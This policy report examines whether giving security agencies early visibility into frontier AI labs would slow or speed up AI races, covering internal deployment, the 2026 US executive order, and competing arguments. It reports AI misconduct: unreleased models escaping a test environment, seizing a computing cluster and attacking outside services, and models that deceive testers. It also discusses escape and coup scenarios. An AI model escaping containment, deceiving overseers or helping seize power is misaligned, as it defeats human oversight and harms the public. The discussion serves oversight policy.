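# Would Early National-Security Visibility into Frontier AI Labs Slow or Speed Up an AI Race?

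## What early visibility means and which races it could affect

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, the phrase usually means OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with Meta, Nvidia and a few others behind them. Early visibility means a government body learns what such a lab's models can do before the public does. The lab might notify officials, let them test a model, or have them work on its premises.

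Much of the argument concerns security agencies, meaning intelligence, defense and cyber-defense bodies such as the US National Security Agency (NSA), rather than civilian regulators or standards offices. Some people want these agencies to learn immediately when a lab's models become dangerous or begin to speed up the lab's own research. Others expect this news to start an AI race or worsen an existing one. In an AI race, firms or states compete to reach powerful AI first, and each has reason to trade caution for speed.

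### What happens inside a lab before release

Labs use their models before they sell them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organization Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that such a system is already built and doing useful tasks for its developer.

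A lab can have a model long before outsiders get it. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release, Stix and colleagues report, and the company finished its speech system Voice Engine in late 2022 but made it available only in early 2024. An Anthropic employee has said that the company had a model as good as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT's release. These cases don't prove that labs were hiding a lead. OpenAI seems to have held Voice Engine back out of caution, and Stix and colleagues concede that public evidence about internal use is thin. Still, an outsider who judged the state of the art by publicly available models would have been months behind in each case.

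The internal version of a model can also differ from the public one. Labs often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, including those the public version would refuse. An internal system may have permission to read the company's code, change some of it and start training runs. Kwon and Casper point out that a public chatbot has no such access to its maker's servers, so tests of the public product can miss much of the risk.

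An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that comes from AI systems doing the research that improves AI. At first, a lab's model takes over pieces of that research, such as writing training code, sorting data or running experiments. The lab can run many copies of the model at once. Stix and colleagues give the example of a company that goes from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. The next model then arrives sooner, is a better researcher, and works on its own successor. Progress accelerates if each round shortens the next.

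Nobody knows how far this would go. Experiments need computing power, and a million extra researchers would not add to the supply of chips. But the labs are trying to automate AI research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set internal goals of an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company's model Claude plays an active part in designing the next Claude.

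This loop could begin without outsiders knowing because no step in it requires a customer. When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers analyze it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. Kwon and Casper observe that internal use produces none of these signals. An internal system may also change from week to week, with no version number or launch date to mark a jump in ability.

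A lab might even have reason to release less as its models improve. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic in which the firm with the best automated researchers pulls further ahead, and selling those researchers to the public would also mean selling them to rivals. This part of the argument is a forecast, and the simple version of it has not fit events in 2026, since both OpenAI and Anthropic kept launching strong models. Labs need revenue to pay for computing power. But the forecast is about what they would do once internal use was worth more than sales, and outsiders can't easily tell when that happens.

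Outsiders already have some visibility into frontier labs. Laws in California and New York require large developers to file confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and to report incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Kwon and Casper find that neither law defines the "extensive" use that triggers some of the duties, and that neither provides for independent checks of what companies report. Both are state laws and give national security agencies no role.

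### Seeing, using and controlling

Debates about "government involvement" tend to run together three different things that a government can do with a frontier model.

Strictly, early visibility means only that the government can see the model. How much it sees depends on the method. A notification gives officials the lab's own account of what it has. Access lets them run their own tests, though only on the model the lab hands over, as it was that day. Staff on site could notice how the lab uses the model, which matters most if the worry is automated research. Other industries already work this way. Kwon and Casper mention the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors, who sit inside nuclear plants with real-time access to monitoring data.

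A government can also adopt the model for its own work, which is usually called militarization when that work is military or intelligence work. Three days after signing the order described below, President Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, on AI in national security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it directs the national security agencies to cooperate with AI companies so that agency staff can widely use the most advanced models.

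A government can also control the model or its maker by blocking a release, directing what the company builds or taking ownership. Soft nationalization is a gradual form of this, in which the state gains power over private labs through rules, contracts and pressure without buying them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which made them unavailable to the public. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, treats this as a shift from voluntary review to licensing.

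Seeing, using and controlling a model can each happen without the others. A ministry can buy a released model and learn nothing about what the lab has not released. Officials can ban the export of a model they have never tested. An inspector can spend a year inside a lab with no use for its product and no power to stop it. People who fear early visibility mostly fear that seeing leads to using and controlling. Evidence can support or weaken that claim about how officials behave, but only if "visibility" is defined to exclude use and control.

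### Two races, and what it would mean to slow them

Firms race for customers, investors and staff, and perhaps to build the first automated researcher. States, above all the United States and China, race for military and economic power. Two terms from international relations apply to the race between states. Securitization is the process by which people come to treat a technology mainly as a matter of national security. A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make others feel threatened and respond in kind.

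The same measure can push the race between firms and the race between states in opposite directions. Merging a country's leading labs into one national project would end the race between those firms, but might make the race between states much fiercer. If officials held back only one lab's release, its domestic rivals would gain ground, while the country's position abroad might hardly change. Information also travels differently in the two races. Rival companies learn nothing from a secret notification to the NSA, but the government learns a good deal about where its own firms stand, and a foreign government may learn something too if its spies find out.

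"Slow" is also ambiguous. It can refer to the pace of development, meaning how quickly labs build more capable systems, or the pace of release, meaning how quickly those systems reach customers. Or people may care less about speed than about the margin for safety work, meaning the time and effort a lab can spend on testing and repair before competition forces it to move on.

A government review period can affect launch dates, the pace of development and the margin for safety in different ways. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* reports that an unsigned draft of the 2026 order gave the government 90 days with a new model, and that the final version cut this to 30. A lab that kept to the longer period could have launched up to two months later. Its development need not have slowed, because its staff could have kept training the next model, perhaps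 with help from the one under review. Development could even have sped up if the lab gave its researchers the computing power it would otherwise have used to serve customers. The margin for safety would have grown only if somebody used the extra weeks to find and fix faults. It could have shrunk if a lab with a rival close behind had rushed its own tests to start the review sooner.

### The US scheme since June 2026

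An earlier federal scheme, under Executive Order 14110, required developers of the largest models to report to the government on their training runs and safety test results. President Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian body, also reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements left out other frontier companies.

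In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, and it remains the basis of the federal scheme. Section 3 holds the part that concerns visibility. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the following:

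- A classified benchmarking process, that is, a set of secret tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides where the threshold lies. A model that passes it is a "covered frontier model".
- A voluntary framework through which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
- Government access to covered models, under the same voluntary framework, for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release them to "other trusted partners". The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
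- Joint selection of those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

A final clause says that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the order could not have created a permit system in any case, because it invokes no statute that would support one. These limits apply only to this order, so officials keep any powers they have under other laws, such as those on export controls.

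On its face, then, Section 3 is about visibility. Other parts of the order go further. Section 2 also promotes the use of models by telling CISA to help federal agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals get cyber-defense tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The opening section names "global AI dominance" among the aims of the country's cybersecurity effort, so the scheme has been part of a policy for winning the race between countries from the start.

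The order requires the NSA to test models but does not require labs to hand them over, so the agency needs a lab's consent to test a model the lab keeps private. Breaking Defense (2026) described the arrangement as "no opting-out" of NSA oversight, which is true in that the agency must run its benchmarks whether or not labs cooperate.

The 30 days are counted back from the date on which a lab plans to share the model with trusted partners. If a lab keeps a model in-house for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and then grants the full 30 days, officials get access about five months after the lab's own staff. If the lab never plans to release the model to anyone, there is no date to count back from. A developer may come forward sooner, since the framework allows questions about models still under development. But sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that officials at the White House meetings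 on the framework in August encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, rather than early ones.

The same sources described a framework that covers only closed models, whose inner workings the developer keeps private, and only if they have "state-of-the-art" abilities and pose national security risks. It defined neither condition clearly. Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions* that the White House chose not to publish the framework and that it was still secret in mid-October. By August, the NSA wanted access to all models, not just those in this category, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

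If the concern is an intelligence explosion, the larger gap is in what the order directs the NSA to measure. The benchmarks cover cyber capabilities. The order does not call for a test of whether a model can do AI research, or for a report of how much of a lab's research its models already do. Because both kinds of skill rely heavily on programming, the cyber threshold may well catch the models that matter for research too. But an agency could not learn from a hacking score how many copies of a model a lab is running, on how many chips, or how long the last round of improvements took. A single 30-day look also suits a finished product better than a system that its owners keep changing.

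A separate pact, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", reaches further inside the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with the White House in September 2026. It is a voluntary plan for internal controls and independent audits, which Duball describes as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In early December, a task force under the Director of National Intelligence agreed on a timetable with the companies. According to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form a team that monitors model safety and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and aims to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

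## The case for telling security agencies early

Current US rules don't require a lab to tell a security agency that its models have begun to speed up its own research. Supporters of such a requirement generally think that ignorance makes a race worse, because surprised officials overreact and labs that can't check on one another hurry.

Most of the case comes from four works. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is an essay by two policy researchers about the models that labs keep in-house. Stix and colleagues propose rules for such models. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Ortega designs a system for reporting accidents and near misses to the government. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues make 23 recommendations on behalf of the Institute for Progress, a think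 tank. Several of these proposals involve the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office in the Commerce Department that tests frontier models.

| Proposal | What labs would disclose | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Frontiers | Their most capable internal models, how they use them, and their security plans | The US government, with CAISI doing more of the testing | No deadline, but testing would start earlier in development |
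| Stix and colleagues | What a model can do, who may use it, test results, safeguards and emergency plans | Selected government agencies, and staff who use the model | Before or at the start of internal use |
| Institute for Progress | How far AI has taken over research, how the lab manages the risks, and incidents | Mostly the public, with some sensitive details for the government only | Continuing disclosure, with no single deadline |
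| Ortega | Any event that weakens the lab's written case that a released model is safe for national security | An unnamed government agency | Within 24 hours of discovery |

None of the four proposals makes a security agency the main recipient. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to be the government's hub for AI expertise and gives the NSA the narrower job of helping companies with security. Ortega borrows from rules that civilian bodies enforce for nuclear plants, aviation and biology labs. So a good argument for telling the government early may not justify telling the NSA.

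### Late discovery and panic

Anthropic's staff had Mythos for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. If officials first heard of such a model when it leaked or caused an accident, the public would demand action, and officials who had never studied the technology would choose the simplest measure. With a few months' notice, they could work out which abilities were dangerous and prepare something narrower. *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game*, a commentary from the think tank AEI, describes a government without a reliable view of new capabilities as "reactive by default".

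AI Frontiers points to nuclear power, where the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the Chernobyl accident in 1986 turned the public against the industry. The rules that followed were so strict that construction of new US plants stalled until 2013. The Institute for Progress fears a similar backlash against AI, such as a ban on new data centers. A ban would slow AI research, but it would also leave less computing power for solving other problems.

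An accident of roughly the kind these writers have in mind has already happened. In July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The Institute for Progress finds that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

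Ortega designed the system to catch warnings before they become crises. Before releasing a model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. The company might claim, for example, that the model can't help someone without cyber expertise attack the power grid. If it then found a user getting that kind of help, it would have to report the event even if the attack had failed. The agency would coordinate any emergency response and could then investigate, with access to the model. Ortega admits that a company could reduce its reporting duties by making fewer claims, and suggests that the agency might review each case before release. The system covers only publicly released models, so it would have missed the OpenAI breakout, though Ortega says that companies could write such cases for internal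 models too.

The nuclear example exposes a gap in the argument. After Three Mile Island, the United States built fewer reactors. If an AI accident had the same effect, panic would slow the race, and somebody who cared only about slowing it might prefer not to tell officials early. Late discovery would speed up the race only if frightened officials pushed ahead, perhaps because they assumed that a rival state had a similar model or soon would. That is plausible, but these works offer no evidence for it, only for the weaker claim that surprised governments make worse policy.

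Early news can also cause alarm. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes "an edge of panic" in the AI debate after the limited release of Mythos, whose developer had announced the danger itself. According to a Lawfare article, the administration changed course less than two weeks after the June 2026 order on voluntary sharing. By then, officials had known about Mythos for about two months, so their policy should have been steadier if time were all they lacked, though the agencies were still building the tests the order called for.

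Early notice does little good without a plan for acting on it. In the worst scenarios that the Institute for Progress considers, jumps in ability as large as the one to Mythos would come every week or even every day. By the end of a 30-day review, several newer models would already be in use. The institute therefore wants CAISI to write guidelines in advance, with thresholds for unacceptable risk and commitments about what a lab will do if it crosses one. War on the Rocks describes the same choice for biological risks, between building "the team and playbook" now and waiting until after the next crisis.

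A civilian body could do all this if it had enough skilled people and a senior official to call. The Institute for Progress proposes at least $84 million a year for CAISI and a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. Some test results would need to be kept secret, and a civilian office can do that too.

### Theft of unreleased models

A trained model is a set of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run the model. AI Frontiers argues that a rival state would gain most by stealing the weights before release, because it would then catch up with the lab. If it waited until launch, the lab would probably already be using a better model.

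The Institute for Progress estimates that the US leads China by about eight months. Theft of a model could erase that lead in a day, along with any time the lead provides for safety work. A stolen model that could do AI research would also help the thief build its successor. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, adds that Chinese developers could use a stolen model to train smaller, cheaper ones, getting around US controls on chip exports.

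The labs' defenses look weak against a state. The research organization RAND has defined five levels of security for AI developers, and the fifth should withstand the world's most capable attackers. AI Frontiers notes that Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level two. In 2026 the Institute for Progress still judged that the companies could not prevent well-resourced state hackers from stealing model weights.

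Competition helps explain why labs' security is weak. Completely isolated networks slow research, so a lab that builds them may fall behind one that doesn't. When a lab pays to fix widely used open-source software, its competitors benefit too. A breach might persuade a lab to spend more, but AI Frontiers points out that good security takes a long time to build, so the extra spending may come too late.

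An article in The Cipher Brief warns that Chinese hackers could come to know more about the best American models than US security leaders do. Those leaders might then learn of a model only when somebody used it against the United States. The article recommends that the government find out what labs' internal models can do, including models the labs never intend to release. It also recommends that CISA, the NSA and the FBI publish voluntary guidance on protecting these models, and that intelligence agencies alert companies to foreign hacking.

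A security agency is hard to replace here because intelligence services have sources on foreign hackers that no company or civilian regulator can match. But most of this help goes from the government to the lab, and the NSA can warn a company about an intrusion without knowing how good its latest model is. Knowledge of the model matters more when protection is scarce. The Institute for Progress cites a RAND estimate of $277 million to $345 million for an enterprise-scale data center at one of the two highest security levels. If the government had only one such data center, it would need to know enough about the models to choose which one to put there.

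Telling the government also gives thieves another target. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2025 a federal employee at the Department of Government Efficiency accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's models. The Cipher Brief lists the State Department among the recent victims of Chinese hackers. A spy who stole a notice that a lab had automated much of its research would learn which lab to target, even though the notice contained no weights.

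Preventing theft also does more to keep one side ahead than to calm a race. AI Frontiers presents security as a way of "winning the AI race". The leading country may be more willing to pause for tests if it feels safe from theft, but the country behind it gets no new reason to slow down.

### Holding every lab to the same restraint

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for "pacing" automated AI development. Altman and Amodei have said publicly that they would support managing the pace. But a lab that slows down alone loses ground, and it has little reason to trust its rivals' promises unless somebody can check them and punish a breach. The state can do both if it can see what the labs are doing.

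The Institute for Progress argues that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy and power to coordinate such a change. Its pacing plan would start with thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. Once a lab crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to safety research or to products for customers. AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

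To apply such a rule fairly, officials would need to know how each lab divides its computing power, how often people check the work of its AI researchers, and how far its internal models outperform its public ones. The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish this information but recommends against requiring it by law, so a lab near the threshold could keep quiet. The institute's plan to place CAISI staff inside the companies might fill this gap if every company let them in. The institute also supports bills with narrower duties. Of all the measures in these works, the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, comes closest to an alarm for an intelligence explosion. It would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research.

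Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* that the president already has much of the necessary power. They point to two sections of the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president authority over industry for national defense. Section 705 would allow a confidential quarterly survey of the labs that includes models they use only internally. Section 708 would allow voluntary agreements among labs not to deploy models with certain abilities.

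The second power matters because companies that discuss when to release their products risk breaking antitrust law. The labs' association, the Frontier Model Forum, can share safety methods, but planning releases would be legally doubtful. An agreement under Section 708 would give the labs a legal defense if the attorney general first found that no less anticompetitive option would serve the purpose. The agreement would ease the pressure to launch early, but it would not necessarily affect internal research, since a lab could keep its promise not to release a model and still use it to build the next one.

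Ortega would go further and let the agency order security improvements at all relevant companies after an incident at one of them, so the careful lab would not be the only one paying for better security.

All of this assumes the government wants restraint. A government seeking AI dominance, one of the aims in the June 2026 order, could use the same figures to decide which lab to push harder. Even a cautious government might hesitate to act alone because, as the Institute for Progress warns, purely domestic limits could put US companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones.

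The argument does not require a security agency, because setting a common rule and checking that companies obey it is ordinary regulatory work. Labs might also share commercial secrets more readily with a regulator than with an agency that wants to use their models.

### Negotiating limits abroad

If domestic limits put a country at a disadvantage, the obvious remedy is to get its rivals to agree to them too. To negotiate, a government needs to know how close its own labs are to a proposed limit and what they would give up by stopping there. It also needs to be sure they would comply, since the other side will ask for proof. None of the four works sets out this argument in full, but the Institute for Progress supplies much of it. In August 2026 it urged the United States to use a dialogue with China planned for September to develop guidelines for very rapid AI progress and to discuss how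 each side could verify the other's conduct.

Methods for verifying an AI treaty are still primitive. One idea is to fit data centers with devices that record power use, so that inspectors could infer what kind of work the chips were doing. Another is to rerun a small sample of the computations and compare the results. The Institute for Progress estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on such methods. Until the methods mature, a treaty would need intrusive inspections or good spying. The institute therefore wants intelligence agencies to find large foreign data centers through satellite images, intercepted communications and records of chip sales, much as they now track nuclear material.

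Frazier and Rozenshtein say that their quarterly survey would help the government judge how far ahead the United States is, but the survey could supply information only about American labs. Any competent public body could collect that information. Assessing rivals' progress is a job for intelligence agencies, and reports from American labs would add little to that work.

Knowing where they stand does not always make a deal more attractive to governments, either. A government that learns it is far ahead may see no need for limits, and one that learns it is behind may refuse a deal that would keep it there. When negotiators already want an agreement, good information helps them write one they can keep.

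### Power that nobody checks

Stix and colleagues fear that a company could gain enormous power from an intelligence explosion without outsiders noticing. Outsiders can watch for new data centers and large chip purchases, but the company might need neither if its progress came almost entirely from better software.

Stix and colleagues illustrate the speed with a calculation. They assume that better algorithms ordinarily cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance to a third each year, and that automated researchers raise this yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 9. Since the square root of 9 is 3, the lab would then make a year's ordinary progress in six months. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, though by their own formula it doubles the speed. An outsider could easily miss a change of that size.

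After several such jumps, the company could outcompete other firms in almost any industry it chose to enter. In the worst case, an executive and a few trusted researchers use their unrestricted access to the model to stage a coup against an elected government. Unlike a traditional coup, this would need few people, because the AI could spread propaganda, hack automated military systems and paralyze the defenders' response.

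For this reason, Stix and colleagues want selected agencies to receive a description of each advanced model, and the rules on who may use it, before the company starts using it internally. When the stakes are high, an agency could also veto some decisions about access and use. The veto would give the agency control as well as visibility, so people who fear that visibility leads to control could cite this proposal as an example. In return, the government might offer companies better security or access to energy.

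The connection with a race is indirect. A government that suspects a company of secretly building such power has a reason to seize the company or start its own program. Regular reports could remove that suspicion, but they could also confirm it.

The proposals differ most on whether the public should know. Stix and colleagues would give the public only an outline of each company's safety rules, partly to avoid intensifying a race. The Institute for Progress generally prefers public disclosure, though it would keep some breakthroughs secret. It thinks most frontier labs in the United States and China already know the basic technical facts, so publishing them would not change who is ahead.

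Secrecy makes it harder to prevent unchecked power. If a lab tells only one security agency, everyone else knows as little as before. Stix and colleagues themselves say that a coup would be a more acute danger in a country whose military and security services relied on AI. An agency that depends on a lab's models would struggle to restrain the lab and might be tempted to share in its power. Security agencies would still have to defend military networks against an AI-run attack, but a check on the company would work better if several bodies received the reports, including a legislative committee or a regulator that had no use for the model.

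## The case that early visibility speeds up the race

The NSA both defends American networks and attacks foreign ones, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. People who oppose giving security agencies early notice of powerful models start from this double role. They expect officials who see such a model to want it for their own operations, to want control of the company that made it, or to conclude that the country must hurry to beat China. Most of the writing that makes these arguments is about military AI, state control or racing in general, and little of it considers early notice itself.

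### Agencies that want what they see

An intelligence agency exists to give its country an advantage over adversaries. Suppose a lab warns one that an unreleased model finds software flaws faster than the agency's best staff. The agency learns that the model is dangerous, but also that it would be useful against other countries, and that one of them may soon have something similar. It asks for access and builds the model into its operations. It comes to depend on the model and needs a better one as its targets improve their defenses. The agency now wants faster development, so it pays the lab to build the next version or helps it get chips and electricity.

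*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, describes the later steps. It predicts that once models are central to cyber operations, targeting or logistics, the state will demand guaranteed access and the authority to override a lab's restrictions. The government could then direct part of the lab's capacity and give the lab priority for hardware and electricity. The essay also cites reports that about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, the NSA was already using the model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

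Some advocates of openness between labs and government also want the military to adopt more AI. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025) includes both aims in one strategy and would accept nationalization if necessary.

Military demand could also lower safety standards. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) compare AI with nuclear power. During the arms race with the Soviet Union, the engineer Chauncey Starr calculated how much risk the public should accept from reactors and recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought technical experts should estimate the risks and democratic institutions should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations now use the idea of a race with China to skip that democratic decision, so the armed forces adopt models that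 nobody has held to a comparable standard. An agency that reasoned this way might accept a faulty model because a rival could field one first. But they mainly blame the people who build and promote AI, and they doubt that the models work well enough to bring a military advantage, although Mythos has made that doubt harder to sustain for hacking.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that agencies' use of a model would speed up AI development. Labs already compete hard for customers, and an agency's money would change little unless it came with something the labs lacked, such as electricity or permits. Agencies may also want the models without early notice. The June 2026 memorandum on national security directed them to adopt the most advanced models, whether or not they had seen any before release. Supporters of early visibility can reply that an agency without early notice would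 want the same model at launch, a few months later.

China might react even if the agency's money changed nothing. The Cairo Review says the biggest danger is that each government will take the other's closer ties with its own labs as proof of a military program. It reports that some Chinese analysts already see the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA this way, and that there is no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in China's military industry. If Beijing responded by drawing its labs into military work, the race between states would intensify even though no American lab had sped up.

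### From access to control

Cheng and Katzke introduced the term soft nationalization in 2024 because they thought the US government was unlikely to take over the labs outright. The industry had more than $1 trillion in private funding, and companies such as Google and Microsoft were too large for the government to buy. Cheng and Katzke expected the government to gain power one measure at a time, as new security worries arose.

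Their list of possible measures begins with much the same things that supporters of early visibility want: monitoring, access to models before release, and government staff inside the labs. It then adds permits for large training runs, seats on company boards and state allocation of chips. In one of their imagined scenarios, China and Saudi Arabia lure away American researchers with enormous salaries in 2027, and Washington responds by sending permanent liaison officers into the labs. The officers' first task is to identify the researchers whose travel the government will restrict, so staff who were there to observe would be helping to control the company from their first day.

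Cheng and Katzke also predict that the US government will not slow frontier AI without an international agreement that includes rivals such as China, though it might restrict particular uses that carry a lot of risk and bring little advantage. If they are right, a government that gained power over the labs would decide who got the models and what they were used for, but would either leave the pace of development alone or raise it.

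Anton Leicht's August 2026 essay *Locked Down* gives the most direct account of how visibility leads to control. Leicht thinks the United States had already reached the early stage, in which officials have no legal authority over releases but let developers know they want a say. Developers agree, partly because they fear something worse and partly because their own models alarm them. His examples are the launches that officials delayed or stopped that summer.

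In the middle stage, the 30-day review in the June order turns these habits into a formal process. For Leicht, the order's exact wording matters less than the option to intervene that early visibility gives officials. Officials will be briefed on alarming features and realize they could act. They can delay a launch without banning anything by taking longer over the tests.

Leicht declines to describe the late stage in detail, but he invites readers to work out how quickly a president could use export rules and the Defense Production Act to turn an AI company into a "quasi-governmental body."

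He expects each step to leave some restriction in place. A restriction starts as an overreaction, officials soften it after an outcry, and the softer version stays. Once the government classifies the important facts, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to decide, and outsiders can't check that claim. Control could also last a long time because AI depends on chips and data centers that a state can monitor, and the state could use the best models to police everyone else's.

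Officials might also wait before using their access. *Whether governments will control AGI is important*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that intelligence and military officials could stay informed and involved until the time came to take legal control. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as capable people.

It is doubtful, though, that government control would speed up the race. The slow tests that Leicht describes would delay launches, and he worries more about concentrated power than about speed. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* opposes state ownership and softer forms of control, such as equity stakes, on the grounds that they would harm competition and innovation. If that is right, nationalization would slow American AI down. The argument that government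 control would speed up the race depends on Cheng and Katzke's prediction, which is based on what US governments have wanted in the past. A government that had just watched a lab lose control of a model might want something else.

The Cairo Review's essay supports both sides of this dispute. It describes visibility as the first step in a sequence, followed by government permission for some releases, military integration and, if those fail or a crisis comes, seizure. But it also lists loss of visibility among the events that could push Washington toward a takeover, for example if officials learned too late about a major training run or a jump in ability. Supporters of early notice can argue that regular reports would remove that trigger. Both claims may be true, since routine access could make the smaller steps easier and a surprise could make a takeover more likely.

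The sequence can also stop at its first stage. Cheng and Katzke compare their liaison officers to Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors, who have worked for decades in plants that private companies still own. However, the NSA has many uses for AI models, unlike the commission, which has no use for the reactors it inspects.

### From knowledge to a race with China

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States should race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance on nearly all intellectual tasks. According to the paper, the argument assumes that the first state to build ASI would gain a decisive military advantage, large enough to defeat even a nuclear deterrent, and that states know this and act to protect themselves. A state that didn't know about this advantage would have no reason to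 race. The paper doesn't discuss notices to security agencies, but a report that a lab's models had begun to improve themselves could give a state that knowledge.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see a similar effect on the risk of war. Policymakers who lack concrete evidence will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That may lead them to neglect the danger of losing control of AI, but it also makes them less likely to attack a rival's program. An attack would become more likely if they could see that the rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion, and early visibility could give them that evidence.

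Katzke and Futerman argue that racing is dangerous on the racers' own assumptions. If ASI could defeat a nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack American data centers before the United States finished building it. The United States could avoid an attack if China didn't understand what ASI was, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, but satellites can see large data centers, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety work.

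Success would bring other dangers, because an advantage of that size requires AI to improve very fast, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it. If the developers kept control, they would have the same overwhelming power over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Rendall and colleagues add that a race makes it harder to cooperate with China on safety research and encourages secrecy, which hinders public debate.

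A state might still race. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of an ASI it builds. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival will go ahead, because it sees less risk in building an ASI than in holding back.

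Whether two such states are stuck depends on what each would do if it trusted the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off. Katzke and Futerman call the ASI race a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate it with made-up payoffs, shown here for one of the two states:

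| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

If the rival races, racing is worth 1 to the state and holding back is worth 0; if the rival holds back, racing is worth 2 and holding back is worth 10. The better choice therefore depends on the probability *p* that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is greater than one in nine. Inspections wouldn't have to be perfect to give a state that much confidence. Katzke and Futerman think verification is feasible because an ASI project would need huge, visible data centers, though they concede that more efficient training methods could change this.

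The most important number in the table is the 2, the payoff for racing alone. It is low because Katzke and Futerman believe that a state that raced alone would still face war, loss of control or the end of its own democracy. Officials who believed they could win safely might put 12 there, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. The effect of an early report therefore depends heavily on its content. If a lab tells an agency only how powerful its model is, officials' estimate of that payoff goes up. If the lab also reports that the model deceived its testers or broke out of its test environment, the estimate may go down.

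Officials whose priority is to stay ahead of China might read a safety report mainly for what it revealed about the American lead in AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a column reporting that senior Biden officials talked in public about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but said in private that every move was meant to keep China from getting ahead in AI.

The same quotation exposes this argument's weakest point, the assumption that early visibility would tell officials something new. These officials already thought they were in a race. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recount in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024, and the government's AI Action Plan of 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title. Neither required a secret report from a lab. Supporters of early notice can reply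 that a government like this already has a motive to race but lacks knowledge of the dangers. Beijing also can't react to a secret notice unless it leaks.

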